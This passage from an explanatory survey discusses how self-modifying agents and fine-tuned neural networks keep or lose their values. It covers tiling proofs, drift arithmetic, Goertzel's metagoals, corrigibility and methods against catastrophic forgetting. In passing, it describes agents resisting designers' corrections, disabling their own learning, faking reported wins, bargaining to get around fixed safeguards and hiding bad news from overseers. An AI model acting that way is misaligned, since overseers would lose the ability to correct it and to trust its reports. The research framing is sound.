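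The proof does not favor small patches over complete rewrites. The agent may rewrite itself completely, perhaps to run faster, if the new version acts equally well, and it must refuse even a one-line edit that makes its actions worse. The proof also does not cover every way of cheating. A realistic chess player will not change its utility function, but it might change the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

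The realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrongly specified utility function. A charity whose agent began with a rule against helping unmarried mothers would have this trouble removing the rule. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned about their wishes, the agent may modify itself so that it no longer learns.

### Small errors in approving a change

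The proof assumes that the agent always picks the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examine agents with small flaws. One agent picks actions whose value is within a small amount, ε, of the best. Others choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or the wrong discount factor.

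The worst-case loss of the agent that chooses imperfectly grows exponentially with the number of steps, t. It is about ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The other agents' losses do not grow. The table shows losses for γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, calculated from the formulas of Tětek and colleagues, which are exact up to a constant factor. The maximum loss is then 10.

| Imperfection | Worst loss at step 1 | At step 23 | At step 45 | At step 67 |
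|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong choices | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Discounting accounts for the growth. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the agent counts a loss of 1 that begins 44 steps ahead as 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.01. That is within its margin of error, so it may approve a successor that behaves well for 44 steps and badly after that. One approval is enough for this to happen, whether the change is a patch or a rewrite. An agent whose only fault is in its knowledge never approves a successor that looks worse by that knowledge, so it keeps its original error but adds no more.

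These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. They also leave out human operators who could correct the agent.

### Asking for proof

An agent could try to avoid approving changes by mistake by requiring proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) that this kind of checking has a limit. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it in later versions of itself.

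An agent usually can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do. If it could, it would have little need for the successor. It therefore has to trust the successor on general grounds. Let T be the system of axioms and rules in which the agent writes its proofs, and suppose the agent acts only when T proves that an action is safe. To approve a successor that will follow the same rule, the agent needs to prove, for actions it has not yet examined, that "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe".

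Löb's theorem (1955) limits what the agent can check this way. If a proof system T proves "if T proves s, then s", then T already proves s. So if an agent using T could prove "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action, T would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, provided that T proves that system reliable. But that successor can in turn trust only one with a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the last. The problem comes from the proof system the agent and its successor share, so it arises whether the successor differs by a single line or is built from scratch.

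Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any property tiles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches such proofs for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

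The simplest of these agents chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If reward depends only on outward behaviour, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that makes all its decisions in one computation never has to trust a later self.

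A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, but it may fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. It can therefore end up with $5 instead of $10, which gives it a reason to change how it makes decisions.

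Demski and colleagues prove that, under several further assumptions, this agent also does not strictly prefer to modify itself. One assumption is that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation. Another is that the agent can judge in advance how good its later choice will be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

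*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the second assumption. It proves that if the agent's estimate of its later choice is off by at most ε, then no self-modification can look better to it by more than ε. The error does not grow, unlike the losses that Tětek and colleagues found for agents that choose imperfectly. But the error disappears only if the agent's estimates improve for all possible modifications together, which is not guaranteed. So far, the obstacle from Löb's theorem can be avoided only for idealised agents.

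### Approving every step of a bad series

The realistic agent considers everything its successor will do, including the successor's own changes to itself. People often look only at a change's immediate result. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) illustrates the danger with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Someone then offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be a pacifist with 99% of his reluctance and could give the money to charity.

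The offer is then repeated. The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills but no more. But the Gandhi who gets the sixth offer has only 95% of the original reluctance, so he cares a little less about pacifism and is willing to go down to 90%. At 90%, he is willing to go down to 85%. Each version approves of the next, and Gandhi eventually becomes a murderer, which the original would never have agreed to.

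The story does not contradict the proof about realistic agents. A realistic Gandhi would foresee how his successors would respond to each later offer, and he would refuse the first pill unless he had some way to stop at the fifth. The Gandhi who keeps taking the pills uses his current values, as he should, but he evaluates his successor as if it would make no further changes.

Alexander suggests that Gandhi set up a fence by giving a friend the things he treasures most, with instructions to destroy them if Gandhi ever takes a sixth pill. Five is a Schelling point, an arbitrary line that works because everyone involved treats it as special. The Gandhi at 95% will want to move the fence to 90%, but the friend will still be following the original Gandhi's instructions.

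Alexander thinks slopes like this exist wherever changing the rules also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. In Koch's terms, the change alters both the rule and the criterion, as when the charity's agent starts to judge patches by how many people complain.

### Checking against the predecessor or the original

Gandhi's friend serves as an anchor. Small changes that each pass a check against the previous version can add up to a large drift, as with the charity's thirty patches. Checking each change against the original limits the total drift.

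For a perfect realistic agent, the choice makes no difference, because every successor still acts as well as possible by the original utility function. The two checks give different results when the agent makes small errors or overlooks what its successor will do next.

They also agree for a single rewrite, because the predecessor is the original agent. This gives wholesale rewriting a real advantage, since the old agent can compare the new one with its own values before anything has altered them. In incremental revision, twenty-nine patches have already changed the agent that approves the thirtieth.

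If the anchor is a record of the original agent's decisions, the flood exception will count as drift. If it is a working copy of the original agent, the charity can describe each proposed change and ask whether the copy approves. The copy would accept the flood exception, but it may not understand a proposal that relies on ideas developed since, and a false description could mislead it. Developers who train neural networks use a simpler anchor, an earlier version of the network that they compare with the current one.

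Someone also has to keep the anchor out of the agent's reach. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that this can work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems with abilities as broad as a person's. He expects a system with both fixed and adaptable parts to adjust the adaptable ones until it can get around the fixed ones. It might also ask, bribe or bargain with people to change the fixed parts. His objection applies to Gandhi's friend too, since Gandhi could try to talk the friend out of his promise.

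### How drift adds up

The effect of many small changes depends on their direction and on whether anything pulls the agent back. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 1,000 changes, each of size 0.01.

| Assumption | Distance from the original values |
|---|---|
| All the changes go in the same direction | 10 |
| The directions are random and independent | About 0.32 |
| The directions are random, but on average each change moves the agent 0.001 the same way | About 1.05 |
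| All the changes go in the same direction, but before each one the agent reduces its existing drift to 0.9 of its size | Below 0.1 |

The scale could be the distance between two lists of the weights the agent gives to its aims. It can't be the share of decisions that differ, because that share never exceeds 1.

The first row applies when a constant pressure pushes every change in the same direction. For example, the charity's trustees might ask for a patch only when a grant annoys a donor, so that every patch moves the agent towards what donors like. The second row applies when there is no such pressure and the changes go in random directions. These changes partly cancel, so the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of changes: 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32. A particular agent could end up further away than this.

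The second result no longer holds if the changes are even slightly biased. In the third row the bias is only a tenth of each change, but it accumulates in proportion to the number of changes, while the random part grows with the square root of that number. After 100 changes the two contribute equally to the drift, and from then on the bias contributes more. So to predict drift over a long series, the trustees need to know whether the changes lean even slightly in some direction, much more than they need to know the size of each change.

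In the last row, drift stops growing at 0.1, where the tenth that the agent removes equals the 0.01 that it adds. This assumes that the agent can tell in which direction its original values lie and that it removes the same fraction of its drift however large the drift is. If it removed only a hundredth each time, the limit would be 1.

In a different model, the agent either keeps a value or loses it. Suppose each small change preserves the value with probability 0.999, independently of the others, and a single rewrite preserves it with probability 0.9. After n small changes, the value survives with probability 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 0.9 at the 106th change and is about 0.37 after 1,000. On these assumptions, an agent that needs more than 105 small changes to achieve what one rewrite would should prefer the rewrite.

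Assuming that the changes fail independently can make small changes look riskier than they are. If the risk comes mainly from one hidden flaw in the checking procedure, the changes tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the value survives any number of changes with probability 0.999. However the failures are related, the value survives 100 changes with probability between 0.9 and 0.999, so the small changes are never worse than the rewrite.

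In the model, a lost value also never returns. If an agent without the value instead had a 5% chance of recovering it at each later change, it would have the value about 98% of the time in the long run, and small changes would do better than the rewrite however long the series. The same is true for any chance of recovery above 0.9% per change.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real agent's values, but the calculation shows how reliable each check must be if a lost value can't be recovered. For an agent that expects to make a million independent changes and wants a 90% chance of keeping the value, each change can have only about a one-in-ten-million chance of losing it. Ordinary testing can hardly establish a rate that low, which helps explain why researchers wanted proofs.

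### Making each change smaller than the last

Goertzel's 2024 proposal gives the agent a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. If G(t) stands for the agent's goals at time t, d for a measure of the distance between two sets of goals, N for an interval of time, and c for a number below 1, the metagoal requires

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N))

This means the goals must change less in each interval than in the one before. If the first change has size 0.01 and c is 0.9, all the changes together come to less than 0.1. The table has the same limit, but there the agent kept making changes of the same size and undid some of its earlier drift. Here the total stays below the limit because the changes shrink toward zero, even though the agent undoes none of them.

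The condition compares successive versions with each other, not with the original. If the first change has size 1, the total change can approach 10. The condition also prevents large late corrections, since after 44 intervals a change can be at most 1% as large as the first. An agent that discovers a serious mistake at that point has to keep most of it.

Goertzel expects random influences to keep the changes from dying away entirely. He thinks the goals would then keep fluctuating by small amounts rather than drift without limit. But the condition does not rule out such drift, because nothing in it pulls the goals back to where they started. Fluctuations of 0.01 over 1,000 intervals are just like the changes in the table.

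Goertzel also argues that the whole process is a contraction on average, so two systems with different starting goals will move closer together. According to the contraction mapping theorem, repeated contraction takes every starting point to the same end point. He presents this as a sketch, not a full proof. Even a full proof would show only that the goals become stable. If one agent starts out putting need first and another paperwork, and both arrive at the same goals, then at least one of them has lost its original values.

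Goertzel lists several ways the metagoal could fail in practice. Outside shocks could change the goals faster than the metagoal steadies them, or the agent might put too little effort into pursuing it. The measure of distance might also leave out something important. For example, if it were based only on the wording of the charity's rules, it would show no change when the agent began to judge need by how eloquent applicants' letters were.

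For agents that should keep developing, he offers a looser metagoal, moderated goal evolution, which lets goals change at a limited pace. Since it limits only the pace, the goals could eventually move any distance from the originals.

### Repair between changes

In July 2026, *Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) added a process of repair. The paper begins by imagining that someone deletes the sentence that states an agent's goal. If the goal exists only as a line in a prompt, it is lost, but a person's honesty would survive such a deletion because it also exists in habits, memories and relationships. Goertzel says that a system "possesses" a goal if its ordinary workings would rebuild the goal and its influence on behaviour after such damage.

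He imagines a dial that reads zero when the goal is fully secure and rises as damage accumulates. A system has the goal if its normal operation keeps turning the dial back down and damage turns it up only in proportion to the amount of damage.

Goertzel calls an agent's check on deliberate changes the "gate". His "weave" is the web of memories and connections from which a value can regrow. He argues that an agent needs both. Even a perfect gate checks only deliberate changes, so without a weave the agent loses its values at a steady rate to forgetting, corrupted data and unnoticed tampering. A perfect weave lets the agent recover from small damage, but without a gate, one change that is too large can destroy the weave.

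With both in place, the result depends on whether repair between changes reduces drift by more than the next change, together with any accidental damage, increases it. If it always does, drift stays below a fixed limit through any number of changes. If it doesn't, the values can disappear after a finite number of steps, each of which looks fine by itself. The gate should therefore consider the agent's condition as well as the proposed change, because an edit that would be acceptable once the agent has recovered from earlier damage may be too dangerous before then.

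So each change only has to stay under a limit, which rises with the time allowed for repair. Changes no longer have to bring the agent closer to its goals or be smaller than the ones before. For a rough estimate using the earlier arithmetic, suppose each round of repair reduces drift to 0.9 of its size and the agent wants total drift to stay below 0.1. With one round between changes, each change can be as large as 0.01. With five rounds it can be about 0.041, and with ten about 0.065.

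On this argument, inheritance helps preserve values separately from small steps and checks. A patched agent keeps most of the memories from which its values could regrow, while an agent rebuilt from a specification has only what its builder copies. Goertzel says that a system that changes its structure must also keep a map from the old structure to the new, so that repair processes can find where to reconnect a value. A careful builder could make such a map for a rewrite, but that would take much more work than for a patch.

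The theorems and proofs are in a longer technical paper with the same main title. Goertzel developed that paper in dialogue with Anthropic's Claude and his own software agents. He designed the method for an AI system called Hyperon, and he proposes to test it by copying an agent into a sandbox, deleting the statement of a goal, erasing related memories, and timing the recovery. As of July 2026, those experiments had not been run, so the theory had not passed a test on a working system.

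Readers of Goertzel's post raised two objections. First, the dial measures distance from the value the system currently rebuilds, so it does not distinguish damage from a justified correction. If the charity's trustees delete the rule against helping unmarried mothers, a strong repair process might use the old case files to restore the rule. Second, repairing one value may harm another. An agent with limited time and memory may have to let its rule about spreading grants decay while it rebuilds its rule about need, in which case it never returns to its exact starting point.

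### A value that invites correction

The realistic agent and the self-repairing agent both become harder for people to correct as they get better at protecting their values. One response to this problem is to choose a value that leaves the agent open to correction. An agent is corrigible if it does not try to prevent, encourage or manipulate people's attempts to modify it or shut it down.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2017 essay, *Corrigibility*, that corrigibility has a basin of attraction, meaning a range of starting points from which an agent becomes more corrigible. Suppose an agent mostly wants to help its overseers and keep them in control, but its design contains some errors. The overseers would want to know about the errors and fix them, so an agent that cares about what they want will point out the faults it finds and help fix them. Each correction makes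 the agent a little more corrigible, so its designers don't have to get everything right at the start.

If this is correct, it favours small changes. An agent that moves a short distance and then accepts correction stays within the basin, while a large rewrite could put it outside, where it no longer wants help. It would also solve the problem of the charity's bad rule, because the agent would treat the trustees' deletion as a correction rather than damage.

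Yudkowsky has objected that accepting correction goes against goal-directed reasoning, because an agent achieves more of almost any goal if nobody changes that goal. Everitt and colleagues' result supports this for agents that maximise a fixed utility function. If that function is slightly wrong, the agent protects the error. An agent is pulled towards correction only if it cares more about its overseers' judgment than about anything else it values. Christiano's argument does not establish how close to that ideal an agent has to begin.

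The agent may also be wrong about what its overseers want. If it thinks the trustees mainly want to avoid complaints, it will hide bad news in a sincere attempt to help them, and it won't report this as a fault because it doesn't see it as one. Demski and colleagues describe corrigibility as a form of trust, in which the AI is content to let people make their own decisions. But the agent can influence those decisions. If the trustees gradually come to accept whatever the agent does, it can remain perfectly corrigible while its values and theirs drift together, and only a record of what the trustees originally wanted would show the change.

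## How do trained networks lose what they learned, and what protects it?

The agents in the proofs about self-modification examine each change before they make it, but ordinary neural network training has no such step. The optimizer lowers the loss on the current examples even if this damages something the network learned earlier. When a network loses earlier learning while training on something new, this is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have measured it mostly on skills such as arithmetic and image recognition, so the results are only indirect evidence about values. But a network has no separate store for values, so any values it has depend on the same weights as its skills.

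### How new training overwrites old learning

*A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* reports Robert French's explanation that these networks forget because every input passes through one shared set of weights and nothing protects earlier learning that is still useful. Suppose, for example, that the charity trains a network that scores need by adding w₁ if an applicant has a low income and w₂ if the applicant has dependants. The charity first trains the network to give an applicant with both a score of 1, which leaves both weights at 0.5. It then trains the network only on an applicant with a low income and no dependants, who should score 0.

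1. The network gives the second applicant 0.5, which is too high.
2. Only w₁ contributed to that score, so the optimizer changes only w₁ and lowers it to 0.
3. The first applicant's score depended on w₁ too, and it falls from 1 to 0.5.

With w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, the network would score both applicants correctly. The optimizer doesn't reach these weights because training on the second case doesn't raise w₂. Smaller steps would only take w₁ to 0 more slowly. If the charity mixed the two cases during training, the optimizer would reach the weights that work for both.

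In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the effect with images of handwritten digits. They made several equally hard tasks by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way that differed between tasks. When they switched a network from the first task to the second, its errors on the first rose steeply, and they kept rising with more training and more tasks. Penalizing every weight equally for moving from its old value reduced the forgetting, but then the network could not learn the second task properly.

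### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' remedy was to hold each weight in proportion to how much the old task depended on it. They called the method elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, and it is now a common baseline for newer methods. While the network learns the new task, the optimizer minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to small changes in that weight. Near the point where old training ended, Fᵢ also approximates the curvature of the old loss, so the added term estimates how much the old loss would rise as the weights move. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the term to a spring that pulls each weight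 toward its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

Suppose two weights are both 0 after the old task, and the new task pulls each towards 1 with a loss of ½(θ − 1)². With λ = 1, the total loss for each weight is lowest where θ − 1 + Fθ = 0, so θ = 1/(1 + F).

| F | Weight settles at | Estimated rise in old loss | Remaining new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
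| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Without the springs, both weights would go to 1 and the old loss would rise by 4.625 instead of 0.125. Two equally stiff springs could also keep the rise to 0.125, but the new loss would then be about 0.70 instead of 0.425.

In a harder test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, returning to some of them. Each game was worth up to 1 point, awarded for human-level play. With plain training, the network's total stayed below 1 out of 10 because learning one game ruined its play on the others. A network trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) learned to play several of the games.

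Over a long series of tasks, the result depends on which value the springs are tied to. Suppose ten new tasks in a row pull the first weight towards 1, and F stays at 9. If the developer ties the spring to the newest value after each task, the weight covers a tenth of the remaining distance each time and ends at 0.65. If the spring stays tied to the original value, the weight moves to 0.1 and stays there. The baseline matters here for the same reason as with the charity's thirty patches. Kirkpatrick and colleagues keep a penalty for every earlier task, so the original spring remains, though each new task adds another.

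### How F differs from entrenchment

F plays a role similar to entrenchment in AGM theory, since both give the most protection to what matters most. But an AGM agent always keeps the beliefs it ranks strictly above the one that new information contradicts, whereas a new task can outweigh even a high F. If the new task pulled on the first weight 100 times as hard, that weight would settle at about 0.92 despite its high F.

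Entrenchment also applies to sentences, while F applies to weights. No single weight in a large network represents "fund those in greatest need first", and one weight may contribute to thousands of unrelated answers. F also doesn't enforce logical consistency. A network trained with EWC might say, when asked directly, that the valley post office is shut, and still send applicants there. An AGM agent could not believe both that the office is shut and something that implies it is open.

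EWC also ignores how weights work together. In the example with two applicants, the first case only requires that w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. But EWC assigns each weight its own F, so it pulls each one back toward 0.5. With F and λ equal to 1, w₁ settles at 0.25 and w₂ stays at 0.5, which gives both applicants the wrong score. The full Fisher matrix, which records how each pair of weights interacts, would let w₂ rise as w₁ fell, but for a network with a billion weights it has a billion billion entries.

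In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) show that a fault in EWC makes F almost the reverse of entrenchment. In a network that sorts images into classes, F for the weights that lead to the correct class depends on (p − 1)², where p is the probability the network gives that class. This is 0.16 at p = 0.6 and 0.0001 at p = 0.99. So, other things being equal, EWC protects the weights behind the 0.99 answer about 1,600 times less than those behind the 0.6 answer. Liu and Chang correct this by reversing the sign of the network's raw scores when calculating F, which makes F large where the network is confident and correct.

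One test of the correction used 100 image classes. The network learned 50 classes first and the rest in ten groups of five, without seeing the earlier images again. Its final accuracy over all the classes was 5.8% with ordinary EWC and 58.9% with the correction. A second test split the 100 classes into equal groups. The corrected method ended at 54.8% with five groups and 17.2% with twenty. The classes were the same in both cases, so dividing the work into more stages made retention much worse.

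Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, first specifies what new training should preserve, then derives the penalty from that choice. Preserving the loss on each old example gives EWC's penalty, to a first approximation, and other choices give other penalties. A developer who wants to protect a value therefore has to decide first which measurable quantity represents it.

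### Replay and distillation

A developer can also let the weights change and protect the old behaviour directly. Replay mixes earlier or reference examples into the new training, as the charity would do by training on both applicants together. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for long series of tasks because the number of stored examples grows with the number of tasks. In distillation, one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher. If the teacher is a frozen copy of the network from before the new training, it serves as an anchor to the old behaviour.

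Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, describe several versions, which they use to protect a language model's safety training. They add one of two terms to the ordinary loss:

- Learning without Forgetting adds β · ‖h(x) − h_old(x)‖², where h(x) is the network's last layer of internal activity on a new example x, and h_old(x) is the frozen copy's activity on the same example.
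- Dark Experience Replay adds λ · ‖f(x) − z‖², where x is a stored old example, f(x) is the network's present raw scores for it, and z is the scores the old version gave.

The first term needs no old data, but it compares the two versions only on the new task's examples. If the charity's network trains on drought applications, this term does little to preserve how it treats flood victims. The second compares the two versions on the old cases, and its target never changes because z is a fixed record. Neither method requires the successor to keep particular weights, so either could guide even a network that starts from new weights.

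A third method, A-GEM, compares the gradient on the new data with the gradient on stored examples at each step. If following the new gradient would raise the loss on the stored examples, A-GEM removes the conflicting part. For example, if the new gradient is (1, −1) and the stored one is (0, 1), the second components have opposite signs, so A-GEM changes the new gradient to (1, 0). This works like an automatic version of an agent's check on its own changes, but it protects only what the stored examples cover.

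### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In 2025, two research groups found that one common kind of training causes little forgetting even without such protection. Developers usually fine-tune language models in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce responses that somebody has supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and the optimizer makes those more likely. Training is "on-policy" if it uses responses from the current version of the model.

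Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, to compare the two methods at equal success on the new task. After reinforcement learning, performance on older tasks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar success only by losing older skills, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss of those skills.

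They explain the difference by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y))

Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time, B 10% and C 50%, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning can remove C, which leaves A at 80% and B at 20%. Supervised fine-tuning on a textbook that always gives B pushes the model towards 100% B. Both results are always correct, but the KL divergence of the new answer distribution from the original is about 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that removing the wrong answers and keeping the proportions of the others gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original. They also prove that, under some conditions, a standard kind of reinforcement learning ends at the closest correct policy the model can represent.

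This resembles minimum mutilation, applied to probabilities instead of beliefs, and in these experiments it predicted what survived. To examine it closely, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further only to say whether a digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so the network could succeed in many ways. The table shows how well each measure explained the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, where 1 means it explained all of it.

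| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖original) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Change in weights, weighted by F | 0.58 |
| Total change in weights | 0.34 |

In the language models, KL(original‖new) explained 71% of the variance in forgetting. The proofs concern KL(new‖original), so they only indirectly support KL(original‖new), the best predictor. But both predicted forgetting much better than the size of the change in the weights, which could be large without damaging old skills or small and still damage them.

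Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out the correct answers that would minimise KL divergence in the digit task, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on responses from a model already trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. So in these tests forgetting depended on which of the many successful behaviours the network learned, and either method could lead to one that caused little forgetting.

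In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the tasks it had not trained on. The table gives their results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
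|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning often includes an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. Chen and colleagues removed it, and in most cases the model forgot no more than it did with the penalty. They concluded that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning mainly because its data is on-policy, meaning the current model writes the responses it trains on. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training responses at the start of each pass through the data. Responses written only once, by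 the original model, were not enough.

Training on supplied responses can damage what a model has learned, even when all the responses are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that learning the style of the responses can shift a previously learned boundary between right and wrong answers.

### Doubts about on-policy training and KL divergence

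Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. Across their two smaller models, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation. For instance, when one Llama model was trained on general knowledge, supplied responses moved it further from the original than its own early responses did, but caused less forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise reports that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting. In a 3-billion-weight model that learned to answer science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits (groups of components that work together on a task), though the model learned the new task more slowly.

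The comparison between the two methods is also weakened because they differ in much more than who writes the responses. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled larger language models into smaller ones on medicine, science and arithmetic. They varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the responses, which direction of KL divergence the training minimised, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. At the lower of two learning rates, the average score on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Who wrote the responses made little difference. Across a range of learning rates on the arithmetic task, the teacher's responses led to slightly less forgetting in nearly every case.

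These results suggest that small steps help, but Piskorz and colleagues did not compare many small steps with a few large ones over the same distance. They gave every run 150 steps, so the gentler runs could also travel less far in total. Some of the gentler runs still learned the new task just as well. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but left the model short of the target, even with more passes through the data. Distillation may explain the difference, since the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next word instead of one example to copy.

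*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proves that the forgetting in each step is at most a constant times the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. At a constant loss of 1, ten steps at a rate of 0.01 have the same limit on total forgetting as a hundred steps at 0.001, so splitting a change into smaller steps doesn't lower the limit by itself. It is safer to use a low rate while the loss is high and raise it as the model fits the new data.

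Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested longer series of tasks in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained a model that handles text and images on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, geometry and other mathematics, puzzles, and financial charts. The table compares the model's accuracy just after it learned each task with its accuracy at the end of the series, both averaged across tasks.

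| Training method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO, the best of the other forms tested | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Both standard forms of reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the models still lost 11 to 14 points. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports much less forgetting when robot-control models learn a series of tasks by plain reinforcement learning, so the amount seems to depend on the models and tasks. Chen and colleagues had found in a simulation that reinforcement learning causes more forgetting when the new behaviour is further from anything the model already does.

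Luo and colleagues argue that developers often measure KL divergence on the wrong examples. The usual penalty compares the old and new models on the new task, but what matters is how differently they behave on the old tasks. The first is a good guide to the second only if the tasks are similar. They prove that

loss of reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens (words or pieces of words), and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. For B = 1 and H = 100, a divergence of 0.0002 guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. For responses of up to 1,000 tokens, the same divergence guarantees only a loss of at most about 0.32. So a change that looks negligible at each word can still matter over a long answer.

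For small changes in the weights, this divergence is approximately half the sum of each weight's squared change times its F, ignoring interactions between weights. This is EWC's penalty, with F measured on the old model's own responses. Luo and colleagues avoid calculating F by protecting the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. They also penalise the size of each movement instead of its square, because squaring makes the penalty on small movements very small. Under a squared penalty, ten thousand movements of 0.01 are penalised only as much as a single movement of 1. When they tried the squared penalty on the same weights, final accuracy dropped from 67.3% to 57.4%, which they attribute to many small changes adding up.

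Replay has a different role in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that supervised fine-tuning on new data alone eliminates the old behaviour, even with unlimited data, while reinforcement learning towards a target that includes the old behaviour does not. In reinforcement learning, replay mainly ensures that examples of the old behaviour keep appearing in small training batches.

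### Editing one fact at a time

Model editing comes closest in practice to minimum mutilation. Researchers change a model's answer to one question and try to leave all its other answers alone, often by altering a small part of the weights directly. ROME, a 2022 method, calculates a change to a single layer of a language model that can, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Researchers then check whether the model still gives the new answer when the question is reworded and whether unrelated answers stay the same.

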